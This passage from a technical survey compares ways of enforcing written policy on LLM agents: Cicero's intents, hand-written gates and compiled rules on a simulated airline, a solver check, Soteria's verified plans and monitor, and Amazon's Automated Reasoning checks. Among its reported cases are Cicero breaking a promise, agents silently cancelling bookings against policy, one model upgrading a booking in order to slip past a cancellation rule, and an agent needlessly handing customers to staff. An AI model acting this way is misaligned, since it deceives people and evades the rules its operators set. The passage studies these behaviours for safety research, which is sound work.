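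### What the intents revealed

When Cicero promises not to attack a player and then attacks, its intents show what it planned when it made the promise. If a single network produced both messages and moves, researchers would see only the promise and the attack. If the message contradicts the plan, the language model made the mistake and the filters missed it. If the message matches the plan but the final orders don't, the planner changed the plan later. The two faults need different repairs, because a better filter can't catch a promise that matched the plan when Cicero sent it.

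Intents also made visible how a conversation affected Cicero's predictions and moves. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. If England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85% probability that England's fleet would withdraw, and it moved its armies away from the coast. If England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted with about 90% probability that England would attack, and it kept its armies on the coast. When England instead asked for concessions that would have left Cicero exposed, the planner rejected them.

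However, an intent shows what Cicero planned to do, not why. Cicero chose its plan using a number from the value network, and nobody can tell which features of the board produced that number. Intents also don't cover reassurance, expressions of trust or claims about the past, which can mislead without mentioning a move. People couldn't instruct Cicero to value honesty more, whereas users of VeriPlan state and adjust constraints themselves.

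### Language models at the Diplomacy table

By 2025, researchers could study negotiation in Diplomacy without a purpose-built system. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any language model play the full game, whereas Cicero required human game data and specialized components. The paper also mentions Richelieu, which learns through self-play, and DipLLM, which needs only light fine-tuning. A language model playing alone can write down a plan, but that plan is more text from the same model, and the model may then issue orders that don't follow it. Cicero, by contrast, submitted its last intent as its orders.

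*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) studies some aspects of negotiation that intents leave out. It uses a language model to label the tactics in messages, including reassurance and talk of specific moves, and examines how these tactics relate to success. Such labels can show that a player offered reassurance, but not whether it was sincere.

### Holding an agent to its promises

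Some Diplomacy agents cannot break their agreements. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, agents negotiate joint plans through a formal protocol, and in one version their agreements are binding contracts. Cicero could have had a similar rule. Its planner considered 35 candidate moves per player, and a program could have deleted those that contradicted a promise.

This rule would be difficult to apply because a program would have to find the promises in messages and translate them into formal moves, the reverse of what Cicero did. Wongkamjan and colleagues had people annotate 8,878 utterances from human games. About half contained nothing about moves, and only 598 contained complete information. Most of the rest left out details such as which unit would move or where, which players usually infer from the board. A program that enforced promises using the study's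 detector would often hold Cicero to promises it never made.

An airline has an easier task because it can restrict what its agent promises. If the agent tells a passenger "I'll refund the full €400" and a check then blocks the refund, the passenger has received a false promise, even though the check worked. The airline could require the agent to submit the refund first and mention it only after the system accepts it. That removes the need to interpret the promise, but it works only for actions the airline can complete before the agent replies.

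## An airline agent with fixed checks before each action

Several research groups have tested gates on the same simulated airline. It is part of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents that Barres, Dong and colleagues presented in *τ²-Bench* (2025). The airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read from the database and six that write to it, for example by cancelling a reservation. It also receives a written policy of about 1,240 words. In each of the 50 tasks, a second language model plays a customer with a request.

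The policy's cancellation rules match the invented ones in the running example, except on late cancellations. After 24 hours, passengers may cancel if the airline cancelled the flight, they booked business class, or their insurance covers the reason. The agent also needs an explicit yes for every change to the database, not only for cancellations.

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that an airline run passes if the database ends up in the correct state and the agent has told the customer all the required information. Anand and colleagues note that this scoring misses breaches of procedure, such as cancelling an eligible booking without asking. The answer keys have also had errors. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks in the test's first version, and later versions have corrected many of them.

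### Forbidden calls that succeed

The airline's cancellation tool checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it. It doesn't check the fare, the time of booking or whether the passenger has already flown, because the rules about these appear only in the policy text the model reads. If the agent cancels a booking against the policy, the tool still reports success, and the agent may tell the customer that everything went well.

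Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call this a silent policy violation. When they used GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of its failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool returning an error. That figure also includes failures other than broken rules, such as cancelling the wrong flight or doing nothing when the agent should act, because these don't cause an error either.

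Winikoff (2026), in *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, gives a closer look at such failures. He examined 50 published runs by Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, at the time one of the best models on the airline tasks. It failed seven:

- Three times it misapplied the policy. It treated a booking as less than 24 hours old when it was older, changed a basic-economy booking that it should have left alone, and failed to cancel a business-class booking that the passenger was entitled to cancel.
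- Twice it handed the customer over to a person unnecessarily.
- Once it apparently cancelled three flights instead of two.
- Once it refused compensation, which the policy seems to require. The answer key may be wrong.

Winikoff argues that quite simple symbolic checks would easily prevent the policy errors. They would prevent the first two, but a gate can't make the agent cancel the business-class booking. That flight had departed without the passenger, so a gate that treated every past flight as flown would even block the correct cancellation. The 50 runs also overstate the model's performance, since it passed 86% of them but only 71% of all its runs.

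### A gate for the 24-hour rule

The model got the 24-hour rule wrong because it compared dates and ignored times. Suppose it is 3 p.m. on May 15 and the passenger booked at 9 a.m. on May 14. The dates are one day apart, so the booking looks recent enough, but 30 hours have passed. A gate for the airline's cancellation rules could look like this:

```
def may_cancel(booking, now, reason):
    if booking.any_flight_flown:
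        return False
    return (now - booking.created_at <= timedelta(hours=24)
            or booking.cancelled_by_airline
            or booking.cabin == "business"
            or (booking.has_insurance and reason in COVERED_REASONS))
```

The function subtracts full timestamps, so the 24-hour condition fails. Unless one of the other conditions holds, the gate blocks the call.

The passenger's description of the booking does not affect the result. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Reddy and colleagues report that agents with gates passed this task in all 16 runs, while agents without them passed in at most one run in 16. The reason for cancelling is still unreliable, because it comes from the passenger rather than the database.

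### Four gates and their effect

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates as small Python functions. One checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. The others block changes to the number of passengers, baggage updates that remove bags or charge the wrong amount, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read. When a gate blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

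| Agent and measure | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 5 runs per task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, new random seeds, 15 runs per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tasks passed in all 5 runs | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, 5 runs per task | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The share of tasks passed in every run is a version of pass^k, a reliability measure from the original *τ-Bench*. GPT-4o-mini passed 13 of the 50 tasks in all five runs with gates, and four tasks without them.

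The second set of runs is good evidence that the gain wasn't luck, but it used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show how well the gates would work on new ones. The GPT-5.2 result is weaker because nobody has replicated it and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether emphasizing the same rules in the model's instructions would have helped as much.

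To find out where the gain came from, they separated the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something from the 24 in which none did. Success rose by 19.2 percentage points in the first group and by 5.0 in the second. Weighted by the share of tasks in each group, these add up to the overall gain:

0.52 · 19.2 + 0.48 · 5.0 ≈ 12.4

A gate that blocks nothing does not affect the run, so the 5.0 points are presumably chance variation, and their confidence interval includes zero. Chance may also have contributed to the 19.2 points, but their interval starts at 6.9. The difference was even larger for GPT-5.2, where success rose by 33.3 points in the 18 tasks where a gate blocked something and fell by 2.5 points in the rest.

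### Why one gate did most of the work

Reddy and colleagues also checked each blocked call against the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as correct if the reference solution doesn't make the change the call would have made, and as false otherwise.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
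| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |

They attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate. One likely reason is that blocking a forbidden cancellation can be enough to pass the task. If that cancellation is the customer's only request, the correct final database still contains the booking. The baggage gate mostly blocked changes that the agent was supposed to make, so the agent could pass only by finding another way to make them. Its rule is also harder to program because the free allowance depends on both the cabin and the passenger's membership level.

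An experiment that removed one gate at a time gives this explanation only weak support. It started with these four gates and a fifth for basic-economy bookings. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 points, and removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6. The passenger-count gate blocked only nine actions, all correctly, yet removing it appeared to add 4 points. These differences probably contain a lot of noise.

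If a gate crashes, the software records the error and lets the call through. This keeps programming mistakes from blocking legitimate requests, but the protection can fail without the customer or the agent noticing. For example, if a booking record had no creation time, the subtraction in the 24-hour rule could crash, and the agent could then cancel the booking even if the policy forbade it. For cancellations, an airline would probably do better to block the call and pass the case to a person.

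An agent may still fail its task after a check correctly blocks an action. In one task, GPT-4o-mini kept triggering the same block and failed all five runs. Soteria, which checks whole plans in advance, has a procedure for recovering from a rejection.

### Why gates added little in the shop

τ²-bench also includes a retail shop, where the tools enforce many of the rules themselves. The tool that cancels an order first checks that the order is still pending. If it isn't, the tool returns an error and changes nothing, so the agent finds out about its mistake and can correct it.

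Reddy and colleagues tried gates on eight retail tasks. Successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37. The difference could be chance, although a bug in one gate also blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. They advise skipping such gates or putting the rules in the tool itself. An airline that controls its own booking software could build the 24-hour rule into it. Consent is harder to handle this way because an ordinary booking tool doesn't have access to the conversation.

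### NOMOS: gates compiled from the policy

Engineers have to revise hand-written gates whenever the policy changes. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) generated checking code for airline tools from a policy document. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that its compiled policies raised compliance on customer-service tasks from 48% to 93%. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a newer compiler, but it belongs to their company and they haven't released the code.

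NOMOS gives each sentence of the policy to a language model, gemma-4-26B, which proposes rules. Each rule names a condition and the tools it applies to. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-update tool if the cabin is basic economy. The model goes through the policy five times, and NOMOS keeps the rules that appear in most of the passes. The checks don't use a language model while the agent is running.

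The automation is limited because the model has to pick each condition from a fixed list, and people have already written the code that tests each one. For the cancellation policy, an engineer wrote the code that decides whether a booking is eligible, and the model only connected that code to a sentence in the policy and a tool. Adding or removing a rule of a familiar kind is easy, but a new kind of rule still needs an engineer to write the code.

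Many of the proposed rules wouldn't have worked. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so. That included the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. NOMOS catches such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs. It found structural faults in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules. After repairing some rules, rejecting others and merging duplicates, it kept ten. In a separate test with these checks and the vote switched off, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules could not work.

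### What NOMOS blocked

Yu and colleagues also used gemma-4-26B as the agent, and measured violations with 16 rules they had written by hand. Without gates, 66.3% of the agent's attempted database changes broke at least one rule. With gates, 3 of the 116 changes that went through (2.6%) broke a rule, and all three involved baggage charges.

About 61% of the blocks were for missing consent, but this figure depends on how one reads the policy. NOMOS accepts each yes for one change only. If a passenger agrees to cancel a flight to Rome and a flight to Paris, the agent must ask again before the second cancellation. If one yes can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the violation rate without gates drops to 36.8%, while the rate with gates stays at 2.6%.

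Yu and colleagues also looked for legitimate calls that their gates would block. In the recorded runs without gates, the compiled rules would have blocked 228 calls, and the hand-written rules would have blocked all of them too. But both sets wrongly blocked cabin upgrades on basic-economy bookings. The airline doesn't let passengers change the flights on these bookings, but it does let them pay for a better cabin. In a sample of 43 blocked calls from runs that had passed, at least four were legitimate upgrades. Another 18 were legitimate if one confirmation can cover several changes.

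The agent passed 47.6% of its runs with the compiled rules, 42.8% with the hand-written ones and 39.2% with neither. The gain over no gates could be due to chance for single runs, but it was statistically significant when the agent had to succeed at a task two, three or four times. In retail, the share of violating changes fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, mainly because NOMOS checks consent, which the retail tools don't. Task success there fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could be due to chance.

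With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, airline success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, but database changes fell from 413 to 28 over 250 runs. Since 117 runs passed and at most 28 of them can have changed anything, at least 89 passed without changing the database. An agent can therefore pass much of the airline test by leaving bookings alone, which favours any method that blocks actions. Most customers of a real airline presumably ask for things they are entitled to, so the benefit there might be much smaller and wrongly blocked actions more common.

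### Checking calls with a solver

Some months earlier, *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) had expressed the airline policy as logical constraints. Before each call that the policy restricts, GPT-4o extracts the relevant facts from the conversation. Z3, an SMT solver, then checks whether the policy, the facts and the statement that the call is allowed can all be true together. If they can't, the software blocks the call, sends the agent the conflicting constraints and gives it up to three attempts to revise its plan.

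Translating the policy was the hard part. The most complete automatic translation came from Amazon's Automated Reasoning tool, but it wrote the 24-hour rule in only one direction:

booked within 24 hours → may cancel

This rule allows recent bookings to be cancelled but doesn't forbid cancelling older ones. Cancelling the booking made 30 hours ago therefore contradicts no rule, so the solver allows the call. Winston and colleagues had to find and tighten such rules by hand.

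This error was more harmful because the checker approves any call that the rules and facts don't rule out. A sound checker would approve a call only if they guarantee that it is allowed. If the solver had to prove "may cancel" instead, it couldn't do so for the older booking from the one-way rule, and the software would block the call. But the agent could then do only what the rules expressly permit, and a fact that GPT-4o overlooked could block a legitimate cancellation.

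With GPT-4.1 as the agent, about half of the attempted database changes were invalid without the solver, compared with 29% with it. The agent also made somewhat fewer correct changes with the solver. Its overall success rate was about the same, but its results were more consistent. When a task had to succeed four times instead of once, the success rate dropped by 40% without the solver and by 26% with it.

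| | Hand-written gates | NOMOS | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Reddy and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Winston and colleagues |
| Agent | GPT-4o-mini | gemma-4-26B | GPT-4.1 |
| Source of the facts | Database and proposed call | Tool results and customer's messages | GPT-4o's reading of the conversation and proposed call |
| Bad database changes | – | 66.3% → 2.6% | About half → 29% |
| Wrong blocks | 60 of 302 | At least 4 of 43 sampled | Fewer correct changes overall |
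| Runs passed | 29.6% → 42.0% | 39.2% → 47.6% | About the same |

Readers can't use these figures to rank the three methods, because the agents and the definitions of a bad change differ. Winston and colleagues appear to count every change the task doesn't call for, including a permitted change to the wrong flight. Yu and colleagues count only violations of their 16 rules.

Ordinary code is probably the better choice for rules like the cancellation rules. The function for the 24-hour rule returns False unless one of its conditions holds, so, unlike the one-way constraint, it can't leave late cancellations open. It can also read the booking time directly from the database. A solver becomes more useful when many rules interact or some facts are unknown, and it can also check a policy for contradictions before any customer calls.

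## Soteria: plans proved against policy before the agent acts

When a gate blocks a call, the agent still has to find another way to help the customer, and it may keep trying the same call. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan before it calls any tool that could change a booking. A verifier, a program that tries to prove properties of other programs, checks the plan against the policy. A monitor then checks each call as the agent carries out the plan, and the plan shows the agent how to continue after a block. In one example, a passenger asks the agent to "cancel my reservation and refund me".

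### Rules, tool contracts and a plan

The developers first need formal rules. A language model drafts them from the written policy and the tool descriptions, and people go through the policy clause by clause to correct the draft and fill gaps. This took He and colleagues a few hours per benchmark, and they ended up with 24 formulas for the simulated airline. The rule against cancelling after part of the trip has been flown becomes, in essence,

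∀c: Cancel. ∃d: NoFlown. d ≺ c ∧ d.id = c.id ∧ d.result = true

For every call c that cancels a reservation, there must be an earlier call d to a tool named NoFlown, on the same reservation, that returned "true". The formula therefore requires a particular tool call, and it isn't enough that the passenger hasn't flown.

A formula for the refund requires the amount to depend on the result of an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the agent can't make up a figure. The agent could still get the amount wrong, because the verifier only tracks which tool results went into a value. A refund of ten times the fare would satisfy the rule, since it also depends on the fare. The Soteria paper uses this rule only as an illustration. It isn't among the 24 rules, and the paper lists no airline tool for refunds.

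Each tool also has a contract, with a precondition that must be true of the inputs and a postcondition that will be true of the result. For a payment tool, the precondition might be that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and the postcondition that the tool returns a confirmation number.

The plan consists of states with arrows between them. Each arrow makes at most one tool call and can have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far. This plan for the cancellation is adapted from the paper and uses a simplified policy in which only the 24-hour rule allows a passenger to cancel:

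```
LOOKUP       resv = GetReservation(id)             → CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE    hrs = HoursBetween(resv.created, now) → CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES  if hrs <= 24                          → DO_CANCEL
             if hrs > 24                           → NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL    Cancel(id, reason)                    → DONE
```

### Rejection and repair

Soteria turns the plan into proof obligations, statements that must all be true for the plan to be acceptable, and passes them to a verifier called Dafny. Dafny doesn't try the plan on this passenger's booking. It considers every result the tools could return under their contracts. For each state, Soteria builds a formula Σ that describes what is known when the agent gets there. At DO_CANCEL, Σ combines the postconditions of the two earlier calls with hrs ≤ 24. The obligations cover three properties:

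- **Contracts.** Before each call, Σ and the guard must imply the tool's precondition.
- **Progress.** The agent must be able to reach every state, and at least one guard must be true whenever it does. If the guards were hrs < 24 and hrs > 24, a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would leave the agent stuck.
- **Policy.** Every policy formula must be true at the end of every path, including paths on which the agent refuses the request.

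To check the plan against the policy, Soteria adds a log of calls to the proof and numbers the steps, so "earlier" becomes a comparison of two numbers. On the path to NOT_PERMITTED, the agent cancels nothing, so the rule about flown flights holds. On the path to DONE, the log contains a cancellation but no call to NoFlown, so Dafny reports a failure. Soteria then rejects the plan and sends the planning model the rule that the plan broke.

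The repaired plan must include the missing call to NoFlown and continue to CHECK_AGE only if the answer is "true". If the plan ignored the answer, Dafny would check the case in which the answer is "false", and the proof would fail again. The model gets up to eight retries. If none succeeds, Soteria goes ahead with the strongest partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't prove.

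Developers can save the repaired cancellation plan and reuse it as a sub-plan. A short parent plan then handles the full request by running the cancellation sub-plan and, if the cancellation went through, a refund sub-plan. When Soteria verifies the parent, it checks only the sub-plans' contracts, not their internal steps. This makes plans easier to verify. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 planning rounds produced a fully verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write everything as one plan.

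### Carrying out the plan

The language model then works through the plan, which it is shown as a flowchart that gets shorter as results arrive. Suppose it tries to cancel right after looking up the reservation. The monitor adds the proposed call to the trace, checks the formulas and finds no earlier NoFlown call, so it blocks the cancellation and returns the reason. The flowchart shows the missing check as the next step. The agent calls NoFlown, gets "true", checks the age of the booking and tries again, and the monitor allows the cancellation.

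By default, the agent may depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule. For example, if the passenger also asks about another booking, the agent can look it up. A strict mode allows only the calls the plan permits at that point, so it would block this harmless lookup.

A check that runs before a tool call can't use that call's result, so Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), lets rules refer only to the outputs of past steps. Soteria allows rules about the current result, but can test them only after the tool has run. It also compares each result with the tool's postcondition and aborts if they don't match, because a mismatch means the proof relied on a false description of the tool.

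### Requiring a later step

Suppose the airline adds a rule that a refund must follow every cancellation. When the agent proposes to cancel, it hasn't made the refund yet. A gate that treated the missing refund as a violation would block every cancellation, while a gate that allowed the call couldn't ensure that the refund followed. A verifier can inspect the whole plan and reject it if any path contains a cancellation without a later refund.

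The proof can also show that steps are in the wrong order. For example, a refund tool might require a valid payment card, and a plan might cancel the booking, then check the card and stop if it has expired. The path for expired cards ends with a cancellation and no refund, so Dafny rejects the plan. The planner has to move the card check before the cancellation.

However, this guarantee applies only to the plan, which the agent may not follow. The monitor checks for missing later steps only at the end of the task.

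A gate can also look ahead if a program has worked out the possibilities in advance. For MENTOR, Anand and colleagues turn the rules into a game in which the agent chooses calls and its environment chooses the results. They then compute which calls would make a violation unavoidable and which would help fulfil an open duty. They do this once per manual, while Soteria's model writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation.

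Soteria's experiments hardly test its advantage with rules about later steps. Only two of the 98 formulas for the three benchmarks require a later step. Under those two, the agent must read a file back after writing or editing it. All the airline and retail formulas concern the proposed call or what came before it, so an ordinary gate could in principle enforce them.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues used 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, documents and other software. They ran four language models with Soteria and with four baselines:

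- no guardrail, with the policy only in the model's instructions;
- NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call;
- AgentSpec, a monitor that checks calls against rules;
- Agent Behavioral Contracts, a monitor that checks preconditions and other constraints.

A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any formula. Each table cell gives three percentages: the best baseline's success rate, the highest share of tasks any baseline completed when violations are ignored, and Soteria's success rate.

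| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 / 60.0 / 60.0 | 20.2 / 28.1 / 35.1 | 2.3 / 11.6 / 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 / 56.0 / 62.0 | 38.6 / 42.1 / 45.6 | 2.3 / 16.3 / 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 / 58.0 / 70.0 | 31.6 / 38.6 / 56.1 | 4.7 / 20.9 / 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 / 70.0 / 88.0 | 46.5 / 53.5 / 90.4 | 11.6 / 30.2 / 18.6 |

Soteria had no policy violations in any setting, while the baselines avoided them in at most 93% of tasks. Its average success rate, which counts only tasks completed without a violation, was 1.7 times that of the best baselines. The ratio falls to about 1.16 when all completed tasks count, so much of the reported advantage comes from excluding tasks that the baselines completed with a violation.

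The largest gain was for Opus in the retail shop, and it seems to have come mainly from getting the model to act. Without a guardrail, Opus made the expected change in 57% of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it handed the customer over to a person. In one of those 23, it looked up everything needed for an exchange but handed the customer over instead of making it. When Opus had a plan that named the change to make, it always made a change.

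Opus can do most of these tasks without a plan, though. Anthropic reports in its system card that Opus 4.6 passed 91.9% of the retail tasks at maximum reasoning effort. He and colleagues ran it at low effort, and it completed 53.5% unaided. The plan may partly have made up for the limited reasoning, although the two tests may differ in other ways.

The main results also come from a single attempt per task. Over five repeat runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria succeeded 50.8% of the time on average and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. He and colleagues allowed Soteria only three planning retries in these runs to save time and money, which may explain part of Soteria's drop from 60.0%.

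Planning at every turn is expensive. With Opus, an airline task cost an average of $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guardrail. With GPT-5.4-mini, the cost rose from about $0.03 to $0.125. Planning took a median of 2.7 seconds per turn with Opus, not including the time to carry out the plan. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria reduced their cost with Opus from $0.97 to $0.43 per task.

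### What brought violations to zero

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed, the percentage completed without a violation, and the total number of violations:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One unverified plan | 54 / 44 / 13 | 58 / 32 / 27 |
| With verification | 56 / 46 / 10 | 56 / 32 / 24 |
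| With verification and sub-plans | 54 / 50 / 12 | 62 / 38 / 22 |
| With the monitor as well | 60 / 60 / 0 | 62 / 62 / 0 |

Verification removed only three violations for each model, and the monitor removed the rest. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification once it had sub-plans, so the 12 violations at that stage probably came mostly from the model departing from its plan.

With the monitor, Gemini completed the same share of tasks as before, but without violations. Presumably, when a call was blocked, the agent could usually make the missing check and carry on. He and colleagues hoped the plan would make this possible, but they didn't test the monitor without a plan, so their results don't show how much the plan helped. The monitor's messages name the missing step, so they may also have helped the agent recover.

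Other work suggests that recovery is difficult. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary agents, agents that plan, and agents whose actions must pass a policy check, in airline and retail settings. It reports that the check intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the policy, but that a gap between safety and capability persisted. The study used two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, so the gap may be smaller for stronger models.

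### Measuring violations with the monitor's own rules

He and colleagues measure violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces. The monitor blocks any call that would break a formula, so that call never enters the trace. Zero violations is therefore nearly guaranteed by construction. The rules about reading files back are an exception, since the agent has to do that itself. The result shows that the monitor works as intended, but it is evidence of compliance with the airline's policy only as far as the formulas capture that policy.

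The formulas can also class harmless behaviour by the baselines as violations. An unguarded agent might see from the dates in a reservation that the passenger hasn't flown yet and correctly cancel it, but this is still a violation if the agent never called NoFlown. Another formula requires the same check before the agent transfers a caller with a reservation to a person.

The airline database comparison gives more independent evidence because the benchmark's own reference solutions determine the correct result. Opus completed 88% of the airline tasks with Soteria, compared with 70% for the best baseline. The difference is nine tasks out of 50, from one run each, but it suggests that Soteria helped the agent take the correct actions.

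The results on Toolathlon are less favourable. Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guardrail and 8 with Soteria. Haiku completed 9 with AgentSpec and 4 with Soteria. He and colleagues reply that unguarded Opus finished only 5 of its 13 completed tasks without breaking a rule. They also describe a run in which Gemini wrote a results file without first checking whether it already had content that should be preserved. The risk of losing that content is a good reason for the rule, but a user whose files came out correctly may not care that the agent never read them back. The paper's conclusion that "safety and utility need not be traded off" does not fit these results well.

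### Rules that are missing or too weak

While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones. These fixes were sensible, but the researchers used every task in the airline and retail tests, so none were left for testing the corrected rules.

Some errors remain in the published list. The cancellation formula accepts any insured passenger, whether or not the insurance covers the reason for cancelling. An example plan in the same paper checks that the reason is health or weather, but a plan without this check would also pass verification. The monitor would then let the agent cancel for an insured passenger who had changed their mind, and the run would count as free of violations.

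The compensation rule has a similar gap. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount without checking which applies, so three passengers on a delayed flight could receive $300 instead of $150.

In a more difficult case, a passenger's economy booking wasn't eligible for cancellation. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded the booking to business class, which passengers may always cancel, and then cancelled it. The upgrade is a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, according to He and colleagues, but none of their formulas forbids it. The cancellation formula requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class, so the agent could upgrade the booking, look it up again and cancel. The benchmark gave the run full credit. It scores runs by comparing databases, so its reference solution apparently includes the upgrade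 too.

People disagree about what this policy means, and a proof can't settle that. Anthropic left the airline test out of the Opus 4.6 system card because the benchmark's maintainers hadn't yet dealt with such loopholes. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier model that changed the cabin on a basic-economy booking and then changed the flights, which the policy forbids for basic economy. The model stopped when the policy explicitly stated that it was meant to prevent such changes by any method. An airline that adopted the stricter reading would need a formula that uses the cabin from before any upgrade.

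### What the proof assumes

A Dafny proof covers the airline's policy only if the formulas include every rule that matters. The proof also assumes that the tool contracts are accurate. If a contract omits a side effect, such as the cancellation of a return flight, Dafny can approve a harmful plan. Soteria's postcondition check after the call would also miss the side effect.

The plan can't contain loops either, so the model can't write a plan that searches for flights until it finds one. For steps that need judgment, such as choosing among suitable flights, the plan can call a language model and specify conditions its answer must meet. The proof assumes the answer meets them. Soteria checks this during the run and stops safely if repeated attempts fail.

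Finally, Soteria can only check policy rules about things that appear in the tool calls. None of the 24 formulas covers the airline's consent rule, because the passenger gives consent in the conversation. An agent could therefore cancel a booking without asking the passenger and still violate none of the formulas. This is a large omission, because most of NOMOS's blocks on the same airline were for missing consent.

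If the airline added a tool that records consent, a formula could require that call, but the proof would still depend on the language model recognizing consent correctly. Other rules have no natural tool call to check. For example, the airline might forbid its agent to talk passengers out of refunds they are entitled to. If the agent succeeds in doing so, it never calls the refund tool, so the trace looks the same as if the passenger had never wanted a refund.

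## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: turning written policy into logic

Soteria's developers spent a few hours per benchmark correcting formulas that a language model had drafted. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, sells a service for this kind of work. Its Automated Reasoning checks turn a company's written policy into logic and test a chatbot's answers against it. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a later version of the paper (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives more detail.

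The service checks statements, whereas gates and Soteria check tool calls. For example, it could test the airline agent's message "you are entitled to a refund". According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service returns findings but doesn't block anything itself, and the customer's own software decides whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the user a question.

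### From a document to rules

A company uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. The service splits it into passages, and a language model drafts variables and rules from each one. Every variable has a name, a type and a description in ordinary language. The model writes the rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for SMT solvers, and tries again if a rule contains a syntax error. The service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing, such as "length of service" in one chapter and "time employed" in another.

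People can then review the draft, but this step is optional. They can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in English sentences that the service builds from templates, and write test questions with the verdicts they expect. A solver can generate more test cases from the rules. The service also reports contradictory rules and unused variables, and links each rule to the sentences it came from. Reviewing a draft can be a lot of work. The service produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from one 274-page document.

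### A leave question and seven verdicts

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses parental leave as an example. Full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible, which becomes

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

SMT-LIB puts each operator before the things it applies to, so this means "if the employee is full-time and has more than 12 months' tenure, then the employee is eligible". A full-time employee of 18 months asks whether she can take leave, and the chatbot says yes. Language models translate this exchange into premises and a claim:

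- Premises: isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18
- Claim: eligibleForParentalLeave = true

The solver adds the opposite of the claim to the rule and the premises. Since 18 is more than 12, this leads to a contradiction, so the claim follows and the verdict is VALID.

In general, let M be the policy's rules, P the premises and C the claim. The service goes through these seven verdicts in order and returns the first that applies:

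| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or its translation is too long | An answer with hundreds of linked claims |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few translations agree | "Can they take leave?", with no hint who "they" are |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The text doesn't fit the policy's variables | A question about the weather |
| IMPOSSIBLE | M implies that P is false | A negative number of months, if the rules exclude it |
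| INVALID | M and P imply that C is false | "Yes" after 3 months, if the rules require more than 12 |
| VALID | M and P imply C | "Yes" after 18 months of full-time work |
| SATISFIABLE | M and P imply neither C nor its opposite | "Yes" after 18 months, if the employee might be part-time |

The rule above defines who is eligible but doesn't make everyone else ineligible, so it isn't enough to produce the INVALID verdict in the example. If the chatbot tells an employee with 3 months' tenure that they are eligible, the verdict is only SATISFIABLE. When Winston and colleagues used Amazon's tool on the airline policy, the same error, a rule that works in only one direction, let forbidden cancellations through. Amazon's service approves only what it can prove, so here the error just weakens the warning from INVALID to SATISFIABLE. But AWS suggests that companies may send SATISFIABLE answers with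 a caveat, in which case this employee would still receive a wrong answer.

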